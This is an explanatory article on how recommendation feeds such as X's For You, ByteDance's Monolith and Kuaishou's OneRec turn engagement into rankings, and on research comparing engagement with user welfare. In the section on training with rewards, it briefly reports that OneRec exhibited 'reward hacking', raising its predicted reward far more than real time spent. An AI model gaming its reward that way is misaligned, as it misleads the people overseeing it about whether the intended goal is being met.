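# AI systems already acting on the world: recommendation algorithms, their feedback loops with users, and the oversight they receive

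## What it means for an AI system to be connected to the world

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (videos, posts, products, adverts) for each user based on predictions about that user. Recommender systems fill the feeds of TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, and they choose which products Amazon's customers see first. Like spam filters and many programs that trade shares or set prices, they are AI systems whose outputs reach people or things directly, without a person checking each one. Feeds attract particular attention, partly because billions of people use them and partly because those people, by watching and scrolling, supply the data the software uses to make its next choices.

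A single session on a video app shows how a recommendation algorithm and its user affect each other. A man waiting for a bus opens the app, and a clip of someone repairing a bicycle starts to play. He watches it to the end and plays it again. The next clip is about football, and he swipes it away after two seconds. When a recipe comes up, he opens the comments and reads a few, but doesn't like the clip or write a comment. The app logs the replay, the two-second view and the opened comments. When it requests more clips from the company's servers, a program uses that log to score the candidates, and two of the clips it sends back are about bicycles. He watches one, the app logs that too, and the cycle repeats until the bus arrives, by which time he has seen thirty clips without searching for any.

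The app logs engagement, which is measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. The software predicts what a person will engage with, "whether it's something you like, or that riles you", according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). The prediction can also draw on age, job, location and marital status. Engagement records what the man did, which is only indirect evidence of what he thought. If he watched two seconds of a football clip, he may dislike football, or he may have looked up to check for the bus. The log also covers only the clips that the app played, so it has no record of his reaction to the millions it left out.

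The second batch of clips can differ from the first for two reasons. The simpler one is that the log has grown. The man's recent behaviour is part of the input to the model (the trained part of the software, which makes the predictions), so the model can produce new predictions without changing. The other reason is that the model itself can change. In online training, engineers set the model up to update continually from new user behaviour while it is serving users, so the man's replay also slightly alters the app's predictions for strangers.

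In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that a simpler ranking design had let Instagram's systems take in longer histories of each person's interactions, and that Meta planned to train on more data and respond faster to people's "real-time interests". US watch time on Reels, Instagram's short videos, had risen more than 30% in a year, though that increase also reflects everything else that changed over the year. Li gave more direct evidence when she credited one quarter's changes with a 7% lift in views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook and a 20% lift in time spent on Threads, Meta's text app.

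The standard way to isolate the effect of such a change is an A/B test, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users the changed system and compares them with the rest. The man at the bus stop may be in several of these tests at once without knowing it. Some companies also use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that raise a reward, sometimes counting later rewards too. For a video app, the reward could be the seconds he spends on the next clip, or it could include whether he opens the app again tomorrow.

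### Four questions about a connection

A connection is a channel through which a system's outputs change people or things without a person approving each output. Four questions establish whether a system has one, and of what kind:

1. Does the output take effect without case-by-case approval?
2. Does the system observe the result?
3. Does the result change its later behaviour?
4. Who can stop it?

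The answer to the first question determines whether a system is connected to the world at all, and the other three answers describe the connection. A system "observes" a result if some record of it comes back as input, which does not imply awareness. The answers differ considerably across six systems, most of them familiar.

| System | Effect without approval? | Observes the result? | Later behaviour changes? | Who can stop it? |
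|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine on a laptop | Only on the board | Yes, the opponent's reply | The next move does, the program does not | Whoever is at the laptop |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, the temperature | The next switch does, the rule does not | The household |
| Spam filter that learns | Yes | In part | Yes, after retraining | The mail provider; the recipient in part |
| Medical model with a doctor's sign-off | Not on the patient | Only if staff feed outcomes back | Only after retraining | The doctor, case by case |
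| Language model with fixed weights | Yes, on the reader | Within the conversation | Later replies do, the weights do not | The company; the user can leave |
| Personalised feed | Yes | Yes, within seconds | Yes, the next items and often the model | The company; users only for themselves |

The chess engine does the most planning of the six systems and has the weakest connection to the world. It searches many moves ahead, but its only effect is a new position on a board. If someone links it to an account that plays for prize money, its moves start to affect people's money, even though its code is unchanged. A system's connection to the world therefore depends on how people have installed it, and inspecting the program alone is not enough to identify that connection.

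A thermostat is close to the opposite case. It acts on the house all winter without planning or learning, switching the heating on below 19 degrees and off at 21. It also has a feedback loop, meaning a process in which a system's outputs change the data that shape its later outputs, because its sensor reads the air that the heating has just warmed. The third question therefore covers two cases, since a result can change the next output under the same rule or change the rule itself. Only a change to the rule is learning, so a system can act and respond to its own effects without learning.

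Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace the history of spam filters from the improvised keyword rules of the 1990s, through blocklists that volunteers maintained, to classifiers that large providers train on messages pooled from many customers. Keyword rules act without learning, while classifiers learn from past messages but still don't plan, since they only assign each message to the inbox or the junk folder. Providers also find out about only some of a classifier's mistakes. If a recipient moves a message out of the junk folder, the provider can train on that correction, but if a job offer lands there and the recipient never looks, the provider has no record of the mistake.

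The spam filter also shows why "who can stop it?" needs a separate answer for each party. Recipients have gained, since inboxes at the major providers now hold much less spam than they did in the mid-2000s. Senders are worse off in one way, because the old blocklists had fairly open criteria and a procedure for getting off the list, whereas the classifiers, as Gamba and colleagues point out, give a sender no information about why a message did not arrive. The most capable abusers responded to the filters by moving from bulk mail to targeted fraud. That shift is also an effect of filtering, but it reaches the filter only as a change in the mail it receives.

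A doctor must approve the medical model's output before it affects the patient, so by the definition the model is not connected to the patient. This holds only if the doctor actually reviews the output, and a doctor who signs every suggestion within four seconds is hardly reviewing it. A less obvious problem arises if the software also sorts the queue of scans, so that some patients wait until the afternoon. The doctor approves each diagnosis, but nobody approves the order, which takes effect on its own. One therefore has to ask the first question about each output separately, and specify which effect on whom is at issue.

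A language model can influence a reader's beliefs directly, since nobody approves its answers before the reader sees them. If a developer lets the model send email or run code without confirmation, it can also affect other people and things. The input to each reply includes the earlier conversation, and with it any reactions the user has written to previous answers. In many products, these reactions don't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, while people use it. A company can still train its next version on users' reactions, as some chatbot makers do, but this feedback takes months to affect the model's answers, compared with seconds within a conversation.

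The personalised feed is the only entry that combines a short loop with a learning model. A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, also acts without case-by-case approval, so it too has a connection to the world. But it does not predict engagement, so if the man at the bus stop lingers on his cousin's holiday photographs, the order of the next ten posts stays the same. A personalised feed can learn without planning. A model that predicts only whether the next clip will hold his attention can improve with every session while looking one clip ahead. Whether longer-term rewards add something more like planning depends on the training method.

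A user can close the app, which stops the system from reaching one person for one evening. He can't change the system for everybody, because the software that finds and ranks candidates runs on the companies' own infrastructure and outsiders have no access to its logic, as Gamba and colleagues describe. Oversight is the ability of someone other than the system to see what it does, judge it and make it change. A user who can only close the app sees very little of what the system does and can't make it change. Australia's government has proposed giving users a legal right to opt out of the algorithm, though perhaps not many people would use it. Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer at Flinders University quoted by eNCA, cited a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch personalised recommendations off if they could.

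The four questions do not measure the stakes. Their answers are much the same for a thermostat in a living room and one in a vaccine store, but only the second can ruin a vaccination campaign. A setting is consequential if a system's outputs can affect people's health, money, liberty, beliefs or safety. A system can be connected to the world without being in a consequential setting. The medical model is in a consequential setting even though its outputs cannot reach the patient without the doctor's approval.

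### From relevance to watch time

The earliest recommenders asked people what they wanted. Grundy, built by the computer scientist Elaine Rich in 1979, asked users questions, sorted them into types and suggested books for each type. The consumer platforms of the mid-2000s asked fewer questions and instead recorded more of what users did. They aimed mainly for relevance, meaning items related to what a person had searched for or used before. Amazon recommended products that customers with similar purchase histories had bought, a method shoppers could more or less understand. YouTube relied heavily on click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it.

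Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube changed its main targets to watch time and session length. The choice of target can change which of two videos ranks higher. Suppose YouTube offers each video to 100 people. The first has a lurid, misleading title, and ten people click but leave after 20 seconds on average, for a total of 200 seconds. The second has a plain title, and four people click and stay for five minutes each, for a total of 1,200 seconds. The first video ranks higher by click-through rate, but the second ranks higher by watch time.

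Gamba and colleagues find two explanations in the literature and in YouTube's own statements for the switch from clicks to watch time. One is that clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, while time spent was a better sign that viewers had found something worth finishing. The other is that longer sessions have room for more adverts, and YouTube was then trying to make its advertising business viable at scale. Both can be true, and both would lead to the same decision, so the decision is poor evidence for either. Better evidence would come from what YouTube did when people watched for longer but later judged the extra time badly spent.

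The switch also had technical reasons behind it. Researchers had come to prefer data on behaviour to stated opinions because there is far more of it, it avoids the ambiguity of rating scales (one person's three stars is another's four), and it reflects what people do rather than what they say. Hu, Koren and Volinsky had argued for using such data in 2008. In 2016 the YouTube engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin described a system of two neural networks trained on what people watched, one to find candidate videos and one to rank them.

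Other platforms made similar changes. Instagram replaced its chronological feed with engagement-based ranking in 2016 and later gave prominence to Reels. TikTok went further and built its main feed without reference to whom a user knows or follows. Such a feed can draw on every public video, so it doesn't run out when followed accounts stop posting, as a chronological feed does, and it relies almost entirely on prediction to choose what to show. The large platforms came to infer what people want mainly from how long they stay on an item, whether they finish it, and whether they share it or comment. Ranking by learned prediction was once an addition to search and subscriptions, but it now usually determines what people see when they open an app. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on a January 2026 call that the company was merging large language models with its recommenders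 and that the existing systems were "primitive" compared with what would soon be possible.

### How many people these systems reach

Meta publishes the largest figures, counting an average of 3.60 billion people a day across its apps in June 2026 (Meta, 2026). *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives a daily average of 3.64 billion for the third quarter, up 3% on the year before. These totals overstate the audience for ranked feeds because they include anyone who opened WhatsApp or Messenger, which people use mainly to write to each other. Meta's separate figures from January are a better guide. They put Facebook at more than 2 billion people a day and Instagram at just under 2 billion, with a large overlap that Meta did not report separately. *Meta still has widest social media reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) uses a looser count that gives Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp more than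 3 billion users each.

In an early 2026 filing, TikTok told California's attorney general that "more than one billion people" use its app worldwide. Its disclosures under European law are more exact, showing 189 million monthly users in the EU, 9 million more than half a year earlier, according to *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (Hutchinson, 2026). The same article reports 200 million users in the United States and 30 million in Britain. Even official numbers need some care, because TikTok had announced 200 million European users in September 2025, eleven months before the lower figure appeared.

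At this scale, no workforce could approve every selection a large feed makes, which answers the first of the four questions. If each of Facebook's 2 billion daily users saw only 50 posts a day, the software would make 100 billion selections. A reviewer approving one every second could approve 28,800 in an eight-hour shift, so Meta would need about 3.5 million reviewers each day. It had 66,775 employees at the end of September. Platforms do employ moderators, who can check a video once and remove it for everyone. But a recommender's output is the pairing of one video with one viewer at one moment, so each pairing would need its own approval.

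## How a feed turns behaviour into the next recommendation

Nobody can approve 100 billion selections a day, so feeds rely on a pipeline, a series of programs that cuts millions of posts down to a short ordered list in a fraction of a second. X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because it has published the code behind For You, its main personalised feed. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released the code on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised it within a week and a new version every four weeks. The notes that X (2026) issued with its 15 May update describe how the pipeline handles a request from start to finish.

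### Finding candidates

Suppose the man at the bus stop opens X. X's servers first collect what they hold about him: the posts he recently liked, replied to or shared, the accounts and topics he follows, his IP address and the posts they have already sent him. They then look in two places for posts to show him. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts from all users in memory and returns the ones from accounts he follows. A program called Phoenix searches posts from the whole platform, including those from accounts he has never heard of.

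Running a large model on every post for every request would take far too long, so Phoenix starts with a faster comparison. One neural network turns the man's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. With lists of two numbers, a man at (0.8, 0.1) and a bicycle post at (0.9, 0.2) give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, while the same man and a football post at (0.1, 0.9) give 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17. The small trained model that X supplies with the code uses lists of 256 numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until people and the posts they engage with tend to produce high totals, and nobody assigns the numbers meanings. If this search misses a stranger's post, the man won't see it in that batch, however well the later stages would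 have scored it.

X's servers then look up each candidate's text, media, author and video length, and apply a set of fixed rules. They drop duplicates, old posts, the man's own posts, posts he has already seen and subscriber-only posts he hasn't paid for. They also drop posts from accounts he has blocked or muted, and posts containing a word he has muted. Tapping "not interested" seems weaker than muting a word, since X's notes list it only among the actions that the ranking model predicts.

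### From predictions to a ranking score

The surviving candidates go to the ranking model, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released openly. A language model reads a sequence of words and predicts the next one. X's version reads a sequence of the man's past actions and predicts what he would do with each candidate. X lists fifteen possible actions, and the model gives a probability for each:

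- like, reply, repost, quote or share the post
- click on it, expand its photo, watch its video or linger on it
- open the author's profile or follow the author
- mark the post "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post

The list in the notes may be incomplete. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, from the newsletter codepointer, counts eighteen probabilities and one other measure in the code.

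To order the posts, X has to reduce these predictions to one number, the ranking score. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

The sum includes all the actions. If a weight is the number of points X awards for an action, the score is the average number of points X can expect from showing this post to this man. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post loses points if the model predicts that he will take one of these actions.

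An example shows how much depends on the weights. Someone the man follows posted a photo of a restored bicycle, and Phoenix has also found a stranger's complaint that cyclists are a menace. The weights and probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Complaint: probability | Complaint: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
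| Repost | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Block author | −10 | 0.001 | −0.01 | 0.004 | −0.04 |
| **Score** | | | **0.14** | | **0.09** |

The photograph comes first. If X raises the weight on replies from 1 to 5 and changes nothing else, the photograph scores 0.18 and the complaint 0.29, so the complaint comes first. The order flips at a reply weight of 2.25. X could put the photograph back on top by raising the penalty for a block from 10 points to 50, which would leave the photograph at 0.14 and the complaint at 0.13, even though the man has only a 0.4% chance of blocking the stranger.

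The model's predictions are the same in all three cases. The man's past behaviour is evidence of how likely he is to reply, but someone at the company has to decide how many points a reply should earn. A high score also doesn't show whether the feed is good for him.

X's notes don't give the current weights. Glitchwire's *X Open Sources Its Algorithm Again* notes that the release also omits thresholds and the age limit for posts, which restricts what outsiders can check. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a file in Twitter's 2023 release weighted a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets and a reply that the post's author answered at 75. Under those old ratios for likes, reposts and plain replies, and ignoring blocks, the complaint would score 1.39 and the photograph 0.34.

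According to Social Media Today, Musk has said that the algorithm has been "purely AI" since November 2025, and X writes that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb. That fairly describes how the system predicts engagement, but people still set the weights and write the filters. After the model has finished, X also applies rules that lower the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that a prolific account can't fill the list, and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the man doesn't follow. In codepointer's reading of the code, this last adjustment is a penalty.

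X needs a separate rule for repeated authors because it designed its ranking model to score each candidate post using the man's history but not the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same score whatever else is in the batch, so X's servers can store the score and reuse it. But the model can also give high scores to ten posts that make the same joke, because it can't detect the repetition.

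The servers then sort the posts by score and keep the top ones. They run a final check for deleted posts, spam and violent content only after this selection. Another program places the adverts. The servers also save a record of the request, which helps them avoid sending the same posts again. If the man replies to the complaint about cyclists, his reply becomes part of the history that the model uses for his next request.

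### How the response changes the model

The same reply can also become training data. A training example pairs the data the system had when it showed a post with what the user then did. If the model had predicted a 5% chance of a reply and the man replied, training shifts the model's weights slightly so that it would predict a higher chance in similar cases. The simplest schedule is periodic retraining, in which a company collects examples, trains on them in bulk and replaces the model in service. X's notes cover how the model serves posts but not how often X retrains it.

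Periodic retraining leaves the model out of date between rounds. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper by engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, describes a system that narrows this gap with online training. After ordinary bulk training, the model keeps learning from live behaviour. The engineers say the system runs in BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance product, so the paper is not direct evidence of how TikTok's own feed works.

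Monolith first has to match each action to the recommendation that prompted it. One stream of data records what users did, and another records the information the model had at the time. A program called a joiner pairs them using a key that is unique to each request. A shopper may buy something days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps older records on disk until the matching record arrives. The training machines use each completed pair as soon as they receive it.

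The improved model must then reach users. Monolith's models take up several terabytes, too much to copy every few minutes, but they consist mostly of embeddings for individual users and items, and only a small share of these changes in any minute. The system therefore copies just the changed embeddings about once a minute. It copies the network's shared weights, which change slowly, once a day at a quiet hour. Liu and colleagues calculate that copying 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 numbers each would transfer about 400 megabytes a minute. In a system like this, when one man replays a bicycle clip, the clip's embedding changes, and within minutes the servers use the new numbers to score the clip for other users.

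Liu and colleagues tested how much frequent updates improve a model's predictions by replaying a week of public advertising data. They trained the model on the first five days and simulated live updates, or online training, over the last two. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4% without online training. Updating every five hours raised it to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78% and every half hour to 79.80%, so the last doubling in frequency added very little. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. This effect is far larger, but they don't report how old the comparison model was, and a very outdated one would inflate the figure.

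Liu and colleagues also found that losing some of the data hardly mattered. They had expected to need frequent backups of the training machines, but saw almost no loss of quality when they cut these to one a day. They estimated that a service with 15 million daily users would lose a day of learning about 15,000 of them roughly every ten days.

### Training on rewards

Faster updates don't fill the gaps in the logs, which still cover only what an earlier recommender showed. A model that imitates the logs repeats that recommender's omissions. Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with about 400 million daily users, tried to overcome this problem with reinforcement learning. Their *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that also eliminates the separate stages of finding and ranking candidates.

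Kuaishou's OneRec generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. Each video has a sequence of three codes, from coarse to fine, a little like the country, town and street in an address. The model takes in a user's age, gender and viewing history, which can cover up to 100,000 videos in compressed form, and generates the codes of a video for that person. It first learns to do this by predicting which videos appeared in past feeds.

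Reinforcement learning then changes which videos the model favours. For 1% of the users in its training stream, OneRec generates 512 candidates each. A separate reward model, trained on behaviour such as clicks, likes and long views, gives each candidate a score for that user. Training compares each score with the others in the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four videos score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training makes the model more likely to generate the last two for this user and less likely to generate the others. This training uses live data and runs alongside ordinary training, which leaves out the half of sessions with the shortest playing time.

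The user never sees most of the 512 videos. This lets OneRec learn about choices the old system would not have made, but it also makes the reward a prediction of the user's reaction, so any flaw in the prediction becomes a flaw in the training. When OneRec's engineers generated the candidates with the latest version of the model instead of an older one, the predicted reward rose by 5.61%, but the time people spent in the app rose by only 0.04%. They attributed the difference to slight "reward hacking", in which a model raises its score without producing the result that the score is supposed to measure.

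The choice of reward matters as much as the weights do at X. In one experiment, engineers used reinforcement learning to train OneRec, rewarding only the predicted chance that someone would watch a video. Without reinforcement learning, OneRec's watch time was 1.62% higher than the old system's, and the number of videos viewed was 4.18% lower. With reinforcement learning, watch time was 3.17% higher than the old system's and views were 9.87% lower, so people were watching fewer videos for longer. A broader reward that combined several kinds of engagement raised both watch time and views.

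OneRec also showed people more clips from content farms, accounts that mass-produce recycled videos, unless Kuaishou filtered its output. So the engineers reduced the reward for such clips once they passed a set share of the feed. Exposure to the clips fell by 9.59% and watch time held steady, which suggests that the extra clips had added little watch time.

### Why half a percent matters

Kuaishou compared OneRec with its existing pipeline in a one-week A/B test on 5% of traffic. When the reward model also picked the final videos from OneRec's candidates, the total time people spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in its sister app, Kuaishou Lite. Without that selection step, the gains were 0.01% and 0.06%, and likes, follows and comments fell. Both versions had gone through reinforcement learning, so the larger gains don't measure its effect. A separate comparison of OneRec with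 and without the broader reward comes closer to measuring that effect. The reward increased time spent by 0.26% in the main app and 0.22% in Lite.

For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, a 0.54% increase is about 19 seconds, which is too little to notice. If all 400 million daily users spent an hour and gained as much, the total would be more than two million extra hours a day, which a company that sells advertising can fill with adverts. Successive gains also compound, so ten improvements of 0.5% add up to a little over 5%.

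Large platforms can also detect effects too small to show up in smaller experiments. Suppose a test has ten million people in each group, who average an hour a day and typically differ from that average by about an hour. Chance alone would separate the two group averages by only about 1.6 seconds, so a change of 0.1%, or 3.6 seconds, would stand out. Kuaishou treats a change of that size in stay time as statistically significant.

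A week is too short to show whether people keep up the extra viewing after the novelty wears off, or whether they come to regret it. The number of days people returned within a week, as measured by Kuaishou, rose by just 0.05% in the main app and 0.08% in Lite. The company still expanded OneRec to about a quarter of all requests. It had another reason to do so, since the new system cost only 10.6% as much to run as the old pipeline.

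Kuaishou has since added specialised parts to the model. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2027) describes a version that keeps one general generator and adds smaller ones for watch time, sharing and newly posted videos. Each generator has a quota of the candidate videos, so engineers can shift the balance between goals by changing the quotas. The watch-time generator's reward compares the time someone spent on a video with that person's recent average, so thirty seconds from someone who usually watches briefly can count for more than a minute from someone who usually watches for longer.

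Wang and colleagues tested the system against the single-generator OneRec for seven days on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil. Time per device rose by 0.37%, the number of users still returning after seven days by 0.19%, and the team's measure of exposure for new videos by 2.09%. These gains are in addition to any that the original OneRec brought.

### Notifications and language models

Kuaishou now uses a similar model to choose notifications, which, unlike a feed, can reach people who don't have the app open. The model, described in *HGenPush* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), uses each person's viewing history and the notifications that person has received and tapped. It picks both videos and creators, since some people will return for a particular creator whatever the video is about.

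Training on taps alone had led to clickbait, so Liang and colleagues base the reward on what people do after tapping. Each video in the session that follows earns or loses points:

| What the person does | Points |
|---|---|
| Plays the video for long enough to count, opens the creator's profile or lingers in the comments | +2 |
| Likes, follows, shares or comments | +1 |
| Abandons the video early | −2 |
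| Marks it "dislike" | −5 |
| Reports it | −10 |

The points are added together, so a video that someone plays properly and likes earns 3, while one that someone abandons and reports loses 12. These values come from a working system, unlike the invented weights in the bicycle example. Reading the comments earns more points than writing one. The points are based on what people did, whereas OneRec's reward model predicts what they will do.

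In an A/B test against Kuaishou's existing notification system, HGenPush raised the number of people using the app each day by 0.181%, which would be roughly 720,000 more people a day across 400 million users. Liang and colleagues also report 1.577% more taps on notifications and 0.148% more time in the app. The figures printed beside the three results appear to be p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least that large if the new system had no effect. They are 0.04 for daily users, 0.11 for taps and 0.75 for time, so only the rise in daily users is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

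OneRec and HGenPush use the design of language models but are trained mostly on user behaviour. Companies are now adding models that are also trained on text, which helps most when there is little behaviour to learn from. A new clip or a new user has no viewing record, but a language model can still infer what the clip is about and who might be interested. However, language models are slow, and a feed has to respond within a fraction of a second.

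Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, avoids the delay by doing the reasoning in advance. Its *TGR* (2026) describes a model that infers users' likely interests offline and stores them as short codes for the live recommender to read. In an A/B test on one of Tencent's platforms, the rate at which new users who saw an item went on to take the action Tencent wanted rose by 13.09%. Another part of the system generates the whole list of recommendations as a unit, so unlike X's ranking model, it can account for how items go together.

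Meta is also turning to language models. On the January 2026 call where it reported its gains on Facebook and Threads, Susan Li said the company would use them to understand posts more deeply. She said it was also building new recommenders on top of language models, so that the models' general knowledge could help infer people's interests. Facebook was already showing over 25% more Reels on the day they were posted than in the previous quarter, although Li didn't credit language models with that.

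Meta told investors in January that changes to its advert-ranking models had raised clicks on Facebook adverts by 3.5%. PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* reports a rise of 8.3% for a later quarter, and says a ranking model as large as a language model increased conversions (purchases and sign-ups) by 1.6% in early 2026. Meta's percentages are harder to judge than Kuaishou's because Meta didn't tell investors how long its tests ran or what share of traffic they covered, details that Kuaishou's engineers publish.

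Mark Zuckerberg expects the feed to generate posts as well as choose among existing ones. On the January call he said people would soon open Meta's apps to find an AI that could show them good content "or even generate great personalized content" for them. Such a feed wouldn't need to search for candidates, since it could make a clip for the man at the bus stop and log how long he watched it.

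## Engagement and what users want

Engagement is only indirect evidence of what people want, which can mean what they click or watch, what they enjoy at the time, what they endorse on reflection, or what is good for them. Engagement is a useful measure only because these often coincide, but they can differ, especially late at night.

Suppose the man from the bus stop opens the app in bed at 11:30 p.m., meaning to watch one clip, and puts the phone down at 1 a.m. The table covers four of the clips in his feed.

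| Clip | What he did | Did he enjoy it? | Does he endorse it the next morning? | Was it good for him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists falling into canals | Watched it twice | Yes | No | No, it cost him sleep |
| A rant against cycle lanes | Watched it all and replied | No, it made him angry | No | No |
| How to spot a cracked bicycle fork | Swiped it away | No | Yes, he wishes he had watched it | It would have been, because his fork is cracked |
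| How to thrive on five hours' sleep | Watched it all | Yes | Yes | No, the advice is wrong |

The rant did well on engagement and the repair clip failed. Asking him the next morning would correct both of those results, but not the one for the sleep advice, because he believes the advice, and careful reflection on a false belief can still lead him to the wrong answer.

More behavioural data would help only up to a point, because the same behaviour can have different explanations. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines a viewer who skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds, and lists six explanations that would all produce the same log entry. The viewer may like videos such as the second, or have no preference between the two. He may think the second a waste of time and prefer the first, or think both a waste and want something else. His spouse may have been talking to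 him, or he may have watched out of hatred. The economist Amartya Sen made the general point in the 1970s, and Brown illustrates it with a smoker buying another pack, who may be enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed.

Brown's argument rests on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another clip, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want it. On this view, people are truer to themselves when they act on desires they endorse, and feeds that rely on clicks and viewing time work against this by design. Brown cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered people limits on phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them, which people happy with their habits would have had little reason to do. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve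 weeks.

People can miss things about themselves even when they reflect, and their behaviour sometimes reveals what they haven't yet put into words. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. A service that followed only her stated interests might not have suggested them. Such inferences are risky, however, when users can't find out why they see something, since the reason could be as trivial as their neighbourhood.

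### Two selves with one account

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a video platform to a party host who keeps refilling the crisps because the guests keep emptying the bowl. In their mathematical model, two selves share one account. If a clip hooks the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay, and it also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The model has four quantities:

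- *v* is the average value of a clip to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each clip, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *p* is "moreishness", the chance that a clip hooks the impulsive self.

At first the reflective self wants to be there. This lasts 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each is worth v − W. Then it has had enough, but the user stays until a clip fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each costs W. Therefore:

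session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both numbers are zero. The next table uses the illustrative values v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Clips per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Clips he wants more of | 0.89 | 0 | about 9 | about 9 |
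| Clips that hook him | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Clips that hook him even more | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer would see sessions grow from five clips to nine in both the second and third rows, although the user gains in one and loses in the other. If p keeps rising, sessions reach ten clips at p = 0.83, where welfare is zero. Beyond that the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The result doesn't depend on greed, because they assume a company that wants its users to be happy and relies on session length because it can't observe happiness.

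Moreishness can benefit users if the more moreish clips are also better. If value v rises with moreishness p, so that v = 2 + p, the user is best off at p = 0.55, but session length peaks at about p = 0.90. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of what users want when nobody is impulsive, for example if a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have answered the question. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly ideal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

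Kleinberg and colleagues' theory describes how engagement and welfare could diverge, but it doesn't measure how often they do. It assumes that people can foresee how much they will overuse an app, and it leaves out how past viewing affects what people want later. To check a real platform, they suggest surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming.

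### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users a similar question about individual posts in an audit of the platform (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users through an online crowd-work site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, so they couldn't easily tell which feed a tweet came from.

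Milli and colleagues report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Twitter's ranking showed users angrier tweets than the chronological feed did (0.47), and the gap was wider among political tweets (0.75). The political tweets it selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both 0.24). The selected tweets made readers angrier (0.27) but also slightly happier (0.12). The political ones left readers with a worse view of their political opponents (0.17), though a single sitting can't show whether that lasted.

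The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, participants slightly preferred Twitter's choices to the chronological ones (0.06), but they liked its political choices less (−0.18). These ratings don't match the effect on engagement, since Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person had answered "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The simulated feed was less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than Twitter's. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People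 who choose their own feed may therefore get a calmer one by hearing less from people who disagree with them.

That cost may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply without any increase in content from the reader's own side. Both simulations used only twenty tweets per person, about half picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from opponents more easily. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Because nobody used the simulated feeds, the audit can't show whether people would have come back to them.

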